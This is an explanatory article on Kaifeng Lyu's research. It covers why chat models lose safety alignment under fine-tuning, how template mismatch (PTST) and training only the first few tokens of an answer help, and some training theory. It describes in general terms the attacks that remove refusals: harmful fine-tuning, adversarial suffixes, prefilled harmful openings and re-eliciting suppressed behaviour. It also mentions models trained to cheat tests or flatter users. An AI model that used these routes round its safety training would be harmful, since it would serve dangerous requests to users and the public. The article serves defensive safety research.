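# Kaifeng Lyu on why safety alignment is fragile under fine-tuning, and on the theory of neural network training

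## Who is Kaifeng Lyu, and what does he want a theory of AI safety to explain?

Kaifeng Lyu (吕凯风) is a machine learning theorist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies which neural network a training method arrives at, out of the many that fit the data, and how that network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. His work on AI safety includes two papers on language models. One, on prompt templates, deals with chat models that become less safe when their owners train them further. The other, on "shallow" safety alignment, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

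Lyu earned his bachelor's degree in 2019 from Tsinghua's Yao Class, a computer science programme headed by Andrew Yao, where Jian Li advised him. In 2014 he had founded the Universal Online Judge, a site popular in China that tests solutions to programming-contest problems. Some of his early papers are on algorithms and complexity theory, including one with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. He completed a PhD at Princeton under Sanjeev Arora in 2024 and held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. According to Tsinghua University's *Kaifeng Lyu* page, he is now an assistant professor at its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS). He leads the Foundations of Machine Learning Lab there, which combines theory with experiments.

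On his homepage Lyu writes that a good theory "should come from practice and be able to advance practice". He thinks theorists should start from something important that people observe in real systems, explain it mathematically, then use the explanation to guide what engineers do. The announcement for M3L (2024), a workshop on the mathematics of machine learning that he helped organise, made a similar case. It described deep learning practice as still "largely an art form" and noted how expensive guesswork becomes with very large models. Lyu's safety papers are the more practical part of his work, and they report measurements on real chat models and propose remedies to try. Most of his theorems concern networks far simpler than a chat model, so applying them to chat models takes a separate argument.

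Lyu's starting point on safety is that machine learning usually optimises average performance, while safety problems can show up in extreme cases. If ℓ(θ, x) is the error that a network with weights θ makes on input x, training adjusts θ to make the average of ℓ(θ, x) small. Safety depends on something closer to the largest value of ℓ(θ, x) over everything a user might type, which can be very large even when the average is tiny. A chat model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million has a nearly perfect average, but anyone who finds that request can send it repeatedly or publish it.

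Lyu then asks what fundamentally causes models to fail in the extreme case, what the limits of current alignment methods are, and which security problems nobody can completely avoid. He also asks whether there could eventually be a systematic method, like cryptography, that solves a large class of AI safety problems once and for all. He does not claim to have the answers.

Cryptography is an ambitious comparison for AI safety. A modern encryption scheme comes with a precise statement of what an attacker may do and what counts as breaking it. Often there is also a proof that any such break would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible, so the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Developers of language models mostly patch failures as they find them. An obvious obstacle to doing better is that nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful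 answer.

Lyu's public views on safety are technical. They concern how models fail and the role training plays in those failures, rather than governance or the scale of AI risk.

### How developers build, align and test a chat model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, use the standard definition: a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities (the likeliest one, or a random draw), appends it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the user's request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

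p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the opening of an answer has a good deal of influence over the rest.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, of which a large model has billions. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the average cost L by many small steps:

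θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Because there are so many weights, many different settings of them fit the training data about equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the method and the starting point as well as the data, and Lyu's theorems on training are mostly about that dependence.

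Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain a base model on a huge body of text. This model is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions. They then train it on example conversations. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained further to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety alignment is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely.

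Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular use, often by a customer rather than the original developer. A company that wants a mathematics tutor might start from the aligned weights and train on a few thousand worked problems, using the same kind of update as before. The error now depends only on the mathematics answers, so training doesn't reward refusals or prevent the weights that produce them from changing.

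To find out whether a model is still safe, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests and measure the share that get a harmful answer. This share is the harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second language model usually acts as the judge, using written criteria to give each answer a verdict or a score. If it marks 20 answers out of 400 as harmful, the rate is 5%. The rate depends on the choice of requests, where the researchers draw the line between safe and harmful, and the judge's mistakes, so a comparison between two models on the same list with the same judge is more trustworthy than either number alone. The rate is also an average, so even a rate of zero on 400 requests doesn't rule out a harmful answer to a different request that a determined attacker might find.

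### What a fixed memory cannot do

The clearest example of Lyu's approach to unavoidable failures is a result unrelated to harmful requests. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, whose attention mechanism can use every earlier token. As a result, the memory a Transformer needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the computing time grows with the square of the length. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), including recent designs such as Mamba, process text one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size state, which they update at each step, so they need much less memory and computing time on long texts. Wen and colleagues asked whether an RNN could match a Transformer if it reasoned step by step before answering, a technique known as chain of thought.

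It cannot, as the simplest case shows. The network reads a list of n items and is then asked for the item at position i. Suppose the list consists of 1,000 zeros and ones and the network's state holds 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists but only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so at least two different lists must leave the network in the same state. When asked about a position where those lists differ, the network will give the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them.

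Reasoning steps don't help here because the network generates them after it has read the list, from that same state. They add computation but can't recover information that the state has lost. Wen and colleagues prove this for any recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than the length of the input, however long its chain of thought. Besides looking up a position, the proof covers three other tasks: recalling which token followed a given token, completing a longer phrase from earlier in the text, and checking whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A Transformer of constant size can do all four. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, though, there are other problems that a small recurrent network can solve only with a chain of thought.

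Some tasks that look like pure reasoning also require retrieval. One is deciding whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is a tree, meaning that exactly one route connects any two points. Take two hubs and join every other point to one hub or the other, according to a list of zeros and ones. Then add a line between two neighbouring points on the list. The graph is a tree if those points belong to different hubs, because the line joins the two halves. If they share a hub, the line closes a loop and the halves stay apart. The network must remember the list to answer correctly for every possible pair, and its memory is too small. A Transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph and looking up each next line as it goes.

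There are two ways to close the gap. In the first, the network writes a search pattern, an ordinary program runs it over the earlier text, and the match is added to the context as new tokens. The network's state then only has to hold the current step. The search has to be flexible, because a lookup that only returns the token after a given token is useless on a list where every second token is the same filler symbol. The second way is to add a single Transformer layer on top of the recurrent network and use its attention for the lookup. Wen and colleagues prove that, with either addition, a recurrent network whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length can carry out any polynomial-time computation, given enough reasoning steps. The network does this by writing its intermediate work into the text and retrieving it when needed.

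Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained small Mamba networks and Transformers, with 0.5 to 2 million weights, on the tree problem with graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither learned the task without a chain of thought. Both improved with one, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. Every model came close to perfect accuracy with retrieval, and Mamba with one extra Transformer layer did about as well as the Transformer.

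A second test used existing models with about 1.3 billion weights and 350 questions that all of them could answer when given only the two relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Wen and colleagues then mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs. Accuracy dropped for every model, but it dropped most for the recurrent one and much less for a hybrid with only four attention layers. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, accuracy stayed stable for every model, so the length of the text alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

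The negative half of this result is very strong. No dataset or training method will enable a fixed-memory network to solve these tasks once the text is long enough, though such a network can retrieve well from shorter texts. An answer to Lyu's question about unavoidable safety failures might take a similar form, with a class of systems, a precisely defined task and a proof that covers every setting of the weights. The positive half is weaker, because it shows that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent will find them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the study of training the most challenging but important direction left. They also concede that their search method isn't practical yet, since no training data for it exists.

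In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study when a student model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it. This matters if people are to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They prove that in simple two-layer networks a student can outperform its supervisor merely because it is larger, provided that training stops early enough. They also prove that the gain is limited.

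Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, explain why it helps to stop training the student early. The student learns the parts of the teacher's answers that match the true pattern before it learns most of the teacher's mistakes, and if training never stops, it ends up copying the teacher. The student's error cannot fall below roughly the square of the teacher's. On a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01. Under a simplifying assumption about the random features, Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time gets the student to that limit, up to a constant factor, when the true pattern is simple enough. When the pattern mixes simple and complicated components, the student may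 fall short because different components need different stopping times.

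## Why does harmless fine-tuning make a chat model less safe, and can the prompt template prevent it?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-chat and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers can fine-tune through a paid service. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, counting only a 5 as harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular dataset of general instructions and answers, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates to 12.1% and 23.9%, respectively.

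For Llama, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate, so this could happen to a customer who followed the instructions. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. A provider can try to screen out harmful training data, but Alpaca contains none. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca helped only partly, and GPT-3.5 still ended at 19.7%.

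Lyu and his co-authors noticed that nobody had checked whether the fine-tuning in these experiments made the models more useful. When they repeated the Alpaca run on Llama, the model did not get better at following instructions, so an owner would have little reason to deploy it. For *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), they therefore chose tasks on which fine-tuning clearly improved performance, and asked whether an owner could keep that improvement without the model losing its refusals. Lyu, Haoyu Zhao and Xinran Gu were joint first authors.

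### Fine-tuning with one template and deploying with another

Before a user's message reaches a chat model, the owner's software usually wraps it in a prompt template, a fixed string with a gap for the message. Llama 2's plain template is little more than a marker before the instruction and another after it. A second template adds the standard wording of the Alpaca dataset inside those markers. A third adds Meta's safety prompt before the instruction, telling the model to be "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and to answer safely.

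Owners normally use the same template for fine-tuning and deployment, because a network does best on inputs that resemble its training data. Lyu and colleagues reasoned that if a model picks up a tendency to comply with every request while it learns mathematics, the template used in training should also be the one most likely to trigger that tendency. Using a different template at deployment might then avoid triggering it while preserving the gains in mathematics. They proposed "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST), which means fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment.

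To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed requests that fine-tuned models fail to refuse. AdvBench, a common list of 520 direct harmful requests, was too easy for some of their models. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning weakens refusals more in some categories, including fraud and malware, than in others. So Lyu and colleagues built DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from four categories that fine-tuned models tend to answer. One of their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 0.26% of the requests in AdvBench and 11.00% of those in DirectHarm4.

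The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat for six passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Figures for fine-tuned models are averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful-response rate (DirectHarm4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
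| Plain | Plain | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Plain | Safety prompt (PTST) | 30.00% | 1.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain | Alpaca | 24.74% | 20.50% |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 33.08% | 46.42% |
| Alpaca | Safety prompt (PTST) | 21.76% | 1.00% |

Using the safety prompt throughout, which sounds like the cautious choice, gave a worse result than never using it at all. PTST cut the rate from 18.08% to 1.08% and gave up about 3.5 points of accuracy. (A later table in the paper, based on a single run, has 15.75% and 1.83% for the same two settings, which gives some idea of the noise.)

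To protect the model, the test template has to contain a safety instruction, not just differ from the fine-tuning template. Fine-tuning with the plain template and testing with Alpaca's wording nearly doubled the harmful-response rate compared with using the plain template throughout. The safety instruction works best if fine-tuning used none. Lyu and colleagues also tested Self-Reminder, a safety prompt that puts reminders before and after the user's request. It lowered the rate to 0.17% for the model fine-tuned with the plain template, but only to 6.92% for the model fine-tuned with Meta's safety prompt. The loss of accuracy under PTST also varies. After fine-tuning with Alpaca's wording, switching to the safety prompt lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

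Lyu and colleagues tracked the Llama models over the six passes of fine-tuning. With one template throughout, accuracy and harmful answers generally rose together, so stopping early to limit the harm would usually mean accepting lower accuracy. Under PTST, the harmful-response rate stayed low over all six passes. They saw the same advantage when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger mathematics dataset.

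PTST also worked on OpenOrca, a broad collection of questions with AI-written explanations. Using the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and testing led to harmful responses 21.50% of the time, compared with 2.50% for PTST. The PTST model also answered more easy science questions correctly, 66.04% compared with 52.95%. Each figure comes from one run because a single pass over the data took more than 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

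An obvious alternative to PTST is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe answers, and the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 fell to 2.50%, even with the safety prompt used in both fine-tuning and testing. But most of the added requests were a single sentence long, much like those in the test. So the team wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 requests that begin with a math problem and end by asking for a social media post that promotes something dangerous. For example, one begins with a problem about the price of beer for a party and ends by asking for a post that promotes drunk driving.

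Before fine-tuning, Llama with the safety prompt gave no harmful answers to GSM-Danger. When the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, the rate rose to 38%, or 12% with the safety examples added. With PTST, it was 5% without the examples and 4% with them. The test is narrow because all 100 requests end with nearly the same demand, but they closely resemble the fine-tuning data, and the reasoning behind PTST predicts that safety will degrade most on such requests.

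### Where the protection runs out

PTST prevented less of the safety loss on other models. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on GSM8K ended at 4.50% on DirectHarm4, against 0.75% for the original model with the same safety prompt. The open model Mistral 7B ended at 19.00%, against 4.50% for its original. Both results were far better than those from using the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and testing (27.00% and 48.00%), but neither model was as safe as the original. Mistral's result depended heavily on the fine-tuning template. A bare text format without the chat markers lowered the rate to 5.75%, but accuracy also fell by about two points.

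Fine-tuning also made the model more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Lyu and colleagues tested an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters which, when added to a request, makes the model comply. It succeeded 2% of the time against the original Llama with its safety prompt. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 15% of the time under PTST and about 37% of the time with the plain template throughout.

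PTST assumes that the owner controls the template and that outsiders can only send messages. Anyone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can leave out the safety prompt, which returns the model to the 11.00% of the plain template. Owners may also want to leave it out, because safety prompts can make a model less helpful. Meta removed its safety prompt from the default Llama 2 code after launch for that reason.

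Lyu and colleagues say they don't know why PTST works. They suggest that the model combines the new skill from fine-tuning with the respect for safety instructions it learned separately in earlier training, which is called compositional generalisation. They regard safety loss in fine-tuning as a fundamental problem of language models and want developers to consider it at every stage of training. For example, alignment training could vary the templates so that a model is less sensitive to format changes and more responsive to safety prompts.

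*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reverses the mismatch by adding an instruction during fine-tuning that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then removing it at deployment. The paper compares this method with PTST on Qwen 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. The training data demonstrated the unwanted behaviour directly, for instance with computer code that cheats on its tests, so this was a harder problem than benign fine-tuning. PTST mostly did worse. Every inoculation prompt beat it on the cheating code, and four out of five did so on toxic replies. On a task that taught the model to flatter its users, the best of seven deployment prompts reduced the flattery only slightly. Training instructions unrelated to the bad behaviour also did poorly, which is consistent with the failure of switching from the plain template to Alpaca's wording.

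Changing the prompt can suppress a behaviour without removing it from the model. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that ordinary prompts bring such behaviour back fairly easily. Models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved in unrelated ways when told "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts with the strongest effect put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training, and that similarity of state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. It fits the idea that behaviour returns in the context where the model learned it, but it also points to a weakness in PTST, because a user who can recreate that context within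 a message can bring the behaviour back without changing the template.

### Settings, data and geometry

PTST works around the damage without repairing it. Research on what causes the damage has produced several accounts, and they only partly agree.

The most optimistic explanation attributes much of the safety loss to poor training settings. Qi and colleagues had already noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more harm. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied these settings systematically when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly. They cut the harmful-response rate on AdvBench from 15.96% to 4.62%, with no loss of usefulness. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered the rate to 2.70%. The same averaging cut the rate for a small Qwen model from 63.46% to 3.08%. Lyu and colleagues had chosen their learning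 rate for its mathematics score and lacked the resources to try many others, so gentler training might have prevented some of the safety loss that PTST was used to limit.

Kim and colleagues conclude that owners can largely avoid safety problems this way. That holds better for direct requests than for prompts designed to get around safety training. On one set of such prompts, their averaged Llama model still gave harmful answers 37.25% of the time. Their AdvBench results may also understate the risk. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on OpenOrca with the plain template, it gave harmful answers to 2.12% of AdvBench prompts but 36.25% of DirectHarm4 prompts.

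Lyu also co-wrote *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar argument about models that handle both images and text. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to identify objects in photographs. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its accuracy on unfamiliar questions about unfamiliar images fell by 33.64 points. At a tenth of that rate, it fell by 1.51 points, and the model learned the new task almost as well. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, limited the fall to 2.97 points. These results show losses of ability, and the researchers did not measure refusals.

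They found one kind of forgetting that gentle training did not prevent. When they asked new questions about familiar kinds of photograph, accuracy fell from 53.35% to 42.95%. To find out why, they replaced one of the wrong options with the name of the object in the picture. Accuracy fell to 5.55%, because the model kept naming the object whatever the question was. It had associated the trained behaviour with a familiar input, much as Lyu and colleagues had supposed models do with templates. Mixing in varied instruction data largely solved the problem.

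The evidence on whether LoRA preserves safety is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that it preserved refusals well. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful-response rates from 1–5% to 19–31% on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that methods that train few weights can improve safety, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Part of the disagreement may be noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up changed safety scores by surprising amounts.

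Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They suggest that refusals are most fragile when the alignment data resembles the later fine-tuning data. They aligned their own versions of Llama 2 on 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be either as similar as possible to the later task or as different as possible. Before fine-tuning, both versions gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.67% for the high-similarity version and 39.67% for the low-similarity version. The largest gap they highlight, 10.33 points, appeared when they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

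Similarity thus explains a modest part of the damage, since even the better version lost most of its safety. One result from Kim and colleagues points the other way. Of their three fine-tuning datasets, the one most similar to a set of safety data did almost no harm, though they measured similarity differently and all the similarity values were tiny. The choice of harmless data can still matter a great deal. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless Alpaca questions that ask for lists, which took it from 3.33% to 69.67%. A hundred openly harmful examples took the same model to 64.00%. Hsiung and colleagues suspect that very uniform data encourages overfitting.

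The remaining explanations concern the error surface, which describes how a model's error changes as its weights change. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found that refusals disappeared while usefulness was still declining slowly. The range of weights that keeps a model safe seems to be narrower than the range that keeps it capable, so a change to the weights can make the model unsafe while leaving it competent.

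Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, attribute the loss of safety to conflicting gradients. They find that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while gradients for a new task spread over many, and that the two often oppose each other. When they do, a step that improves task performance undoes some of the safety training. Their method removes the conflicting part of each step. In the simplest case, with a single safety direction s of length 1 and a task gradient g that opposes it, the step uses g − (g·s)s in place of g. They report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety and keeps task performance.

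Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety can fail even when there is no conflict at the start. Let θ* be the aligned weights, g the fine-tuning gradient at that point and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t,

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

If g has no component in the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does not reduce safety. The second term can still point into those directions, because the error surface is curved and the path of training bends. The drift into them grows with t², and the loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, or t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies that loss by 16, so a model could look stable for a while and then fail quickly. A defence that identifies the sensitive directions only once, before training, would gradually stop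 working.

The proof covers only a short stretch of training near the starting point, and it assumes that the curvature pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not check that assumption on real models because doing so takes too much computation. They did confirm that safety depends on a small number of directions. In models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights, they also found that the overlap between those directions and the total change in the weights mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, though not with LoRA. One would expect the same overlap from conflicting gradients, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

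Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reject gradient conflict as the explanation. They argue that a model still recognizes harmful requests internally after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupts the pathway that turns this recognition into a refusal. As evidence that the recognition survives, they point out that a few safety examples restore refusals. A hundred harmless examples are enough to disrupt the pathway, mainly in parts of the network close to the output. LoRA protects the pathway when there is little fine-tuning data but less so as the data grows, which might explain some of the conflicting results. If they are right, PTST is easier to explain, because a safety prompt at deployment would only have to reconnect the model's recognition of harmful requests to its refusals.

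## How far into an answer does safety training reach?

Safety training may change little more than the opening words of an answer, which would help to explain why a few steps of fine-tuning can undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Lyu is the third of the paper's eight authors, and the first, Xiangyu Qi, also led the 2023 study of harmless fine-tuning. ICLR (2025) selected the 2025 paper as one of three Outstanding Papers from an initial pool of 36.

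Qi and his co-authors call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a refusal. A shallowly aligned model nearly always opens with a refusal, so it can pass ordinary safety tests and still give harmful answers whenever something gets it past that opening. Other researchers had noticed parts of this pattern, and some well-known attacks already relied on it. Qi and his co-authors named it and argued that it underlies several weaknesses that had seemed separate, though not all of them.

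### Evidence from the opening words

Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B opens with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested how much these words matter in base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I cannot fulfill" it fell to 5.4%. Starting with "I cannot fulfill" lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 2.7%. Base models learn from ordinary text that a sentence starting this way rarely goes on to help, so developers could make one look safe just by raising the probability of a refusal's first words.

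The next step was to check whether real alignment works this way. KL divergence measures how far the aligned model's next-token probabilities P are from the base model's probabilities Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose there were only two possible next tokens, one of which starts a refusal. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and the aligned model gives it 0.99, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, the divergence is less than 0.001.

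Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer and computed the KL divergence at every position, given the harmful tokens up to that point. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. KL divergence doesn't show whether a difference makes a model safer or less safe, so they also measured behaviour. The aligned models continued a harmful answer more often when they were given more of it, and the rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

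### Why training stops at the opening

A short piece of arithmetic shows how training can succeed by its own measure and still leave most of an answer unchanged. If x is a harmful request, h a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest | x, h₁)

Suppose that a base model agrees to help with a harmful request with probability 0.8 and, once it has agreed, continues harmfully with probability 0.9. The overall probability of a harmful answer is then 0.72. If safety training cuts the probability of agreeing to 0.001 but leaves the probability of continuing harmfully at 0.9, the overall probability falls to 0.0009. A safety test that lets the model answer from the beginning will almost never reveal that the model is still likely to continue harmfully after agreeing.

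The usual training does little to lower the chance that a model will continue a harmful answer once it has begun one. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then break off. In RLHF, developers score the model's own answers, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations left to penalise.

Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the opening of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens on harmless data too. An aligned model tends to open its helpful answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a typical fine-tuning dataset start without one.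 The team hypothesizes that large corrections to these opening phrases also affect refusals, which occupy the same positions.

The timing is consistent with large early gradients causing the loss of safety. On Samsum, a set of conversations to summarise, the rate had already reached 22.1% after ten steps, compared with 25.5% after a full run of more than 600. But an abrupt start to training could produce both the large gradients and the early loss of safety, without one causing the other.

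### Teaching a model to recover

If alignment is too shallow, training could try to lower the second factor directly. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery" examples, each combining a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse at once, as usual. Otherwise, they put 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer first and trained the model to switch to a refusal from there. The resulting text is incoherent, which is one reason it wouldn't appear in ordinary training data. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in harmless Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own original answers.

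The retrained Llama diverged from its base model much further into harmful answers, and it was harder to attack. On the 330 requests, the success rates of three kinds of attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, from 54.9% to 11.3% and from 36.5% to 18.4%. For the last kind, on another set of requests, about 70% of the improvement came from answers that started badly and then turned into refusals, and the rest came from immediate refusals. The model lost little ability. Its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points.

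The protection reached about as far into an answer as the training examples did. When the harmful portion of those examples was at most 5 tokens long, the model continued harmfully 41.8% of the time after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. When the harmful portion was up to 100 tokens long, the rate was 4.5%, rising to 6.7% after 160 tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that not just any extra safety training would have helped as much. (Their first author is Bochen Lyu of the University of Southampton, not Kaifeng Lyu.) They trained Llama 2 on the same safety data in two ways. The model continued a harmful answer of 25 tokens 75.3% of the time when trained with plain refusals only, and 3.8% of the time when trained with refusals placed after a harmful beginning.

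Recovery training also helped the model stay safe after later fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on Samsum, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original Llama fine-tuned the same way. Fine-tuning on harmful data still raised the rate to 55.2%.

### Restraining the first five tokens

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. If the opening tokens carry most of the safety, then holding their probabilities near the original values should preserve it, and the rest of the answer can adapt to the new task. For each token in a training answer, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original aligned model. In place of the ordinary cost, Qi and colleagues use

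−(2/β) log σ(β log r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gradient of this cost is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token's probability rises above its original value, the weight falls, and β controls how fast. At r = 10, the weight is about 0.02 for β = 2 and about 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. So once a token's probability has grown tenfold, training nearly stops raising it if the token is second in the answer, but continues almost normally if the token is in the middle.

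Because the weight begins at 1, the first steps are unrestrained and could do the damage before the constraint takes hold. The team therefore added a warm-up that gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten steps. They also tested the warm-up and the constraint separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a harmful-response rate of 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
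|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

In the paper's main comparison, between the first and last columns, the full method does well on every dataset. Performance drops only slightly on summaries and queries, but accuracy on GSM8K falls from 41.7% to 37.4%. Training takes 5% to 7% longer.

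The middle columns show that a warm-up can provide most of the safety benefit when a well-meaning owner fine-tunes on harmless data. On Samsum, the warm-up alone gives nearly all of the improvement, and the constraint alone gives none. On GSM8K, standard training with a warm-up keeps accuracy at 41.6%, and the harmful-response rate is less than a percentage point higher than with the constraint. Qi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the constraint, which is true for harmful data but not for the harmless datasets taken together. The results on those datasets agree better with Kim and colleagues' finding that gentler training settings prevent much of the damage.

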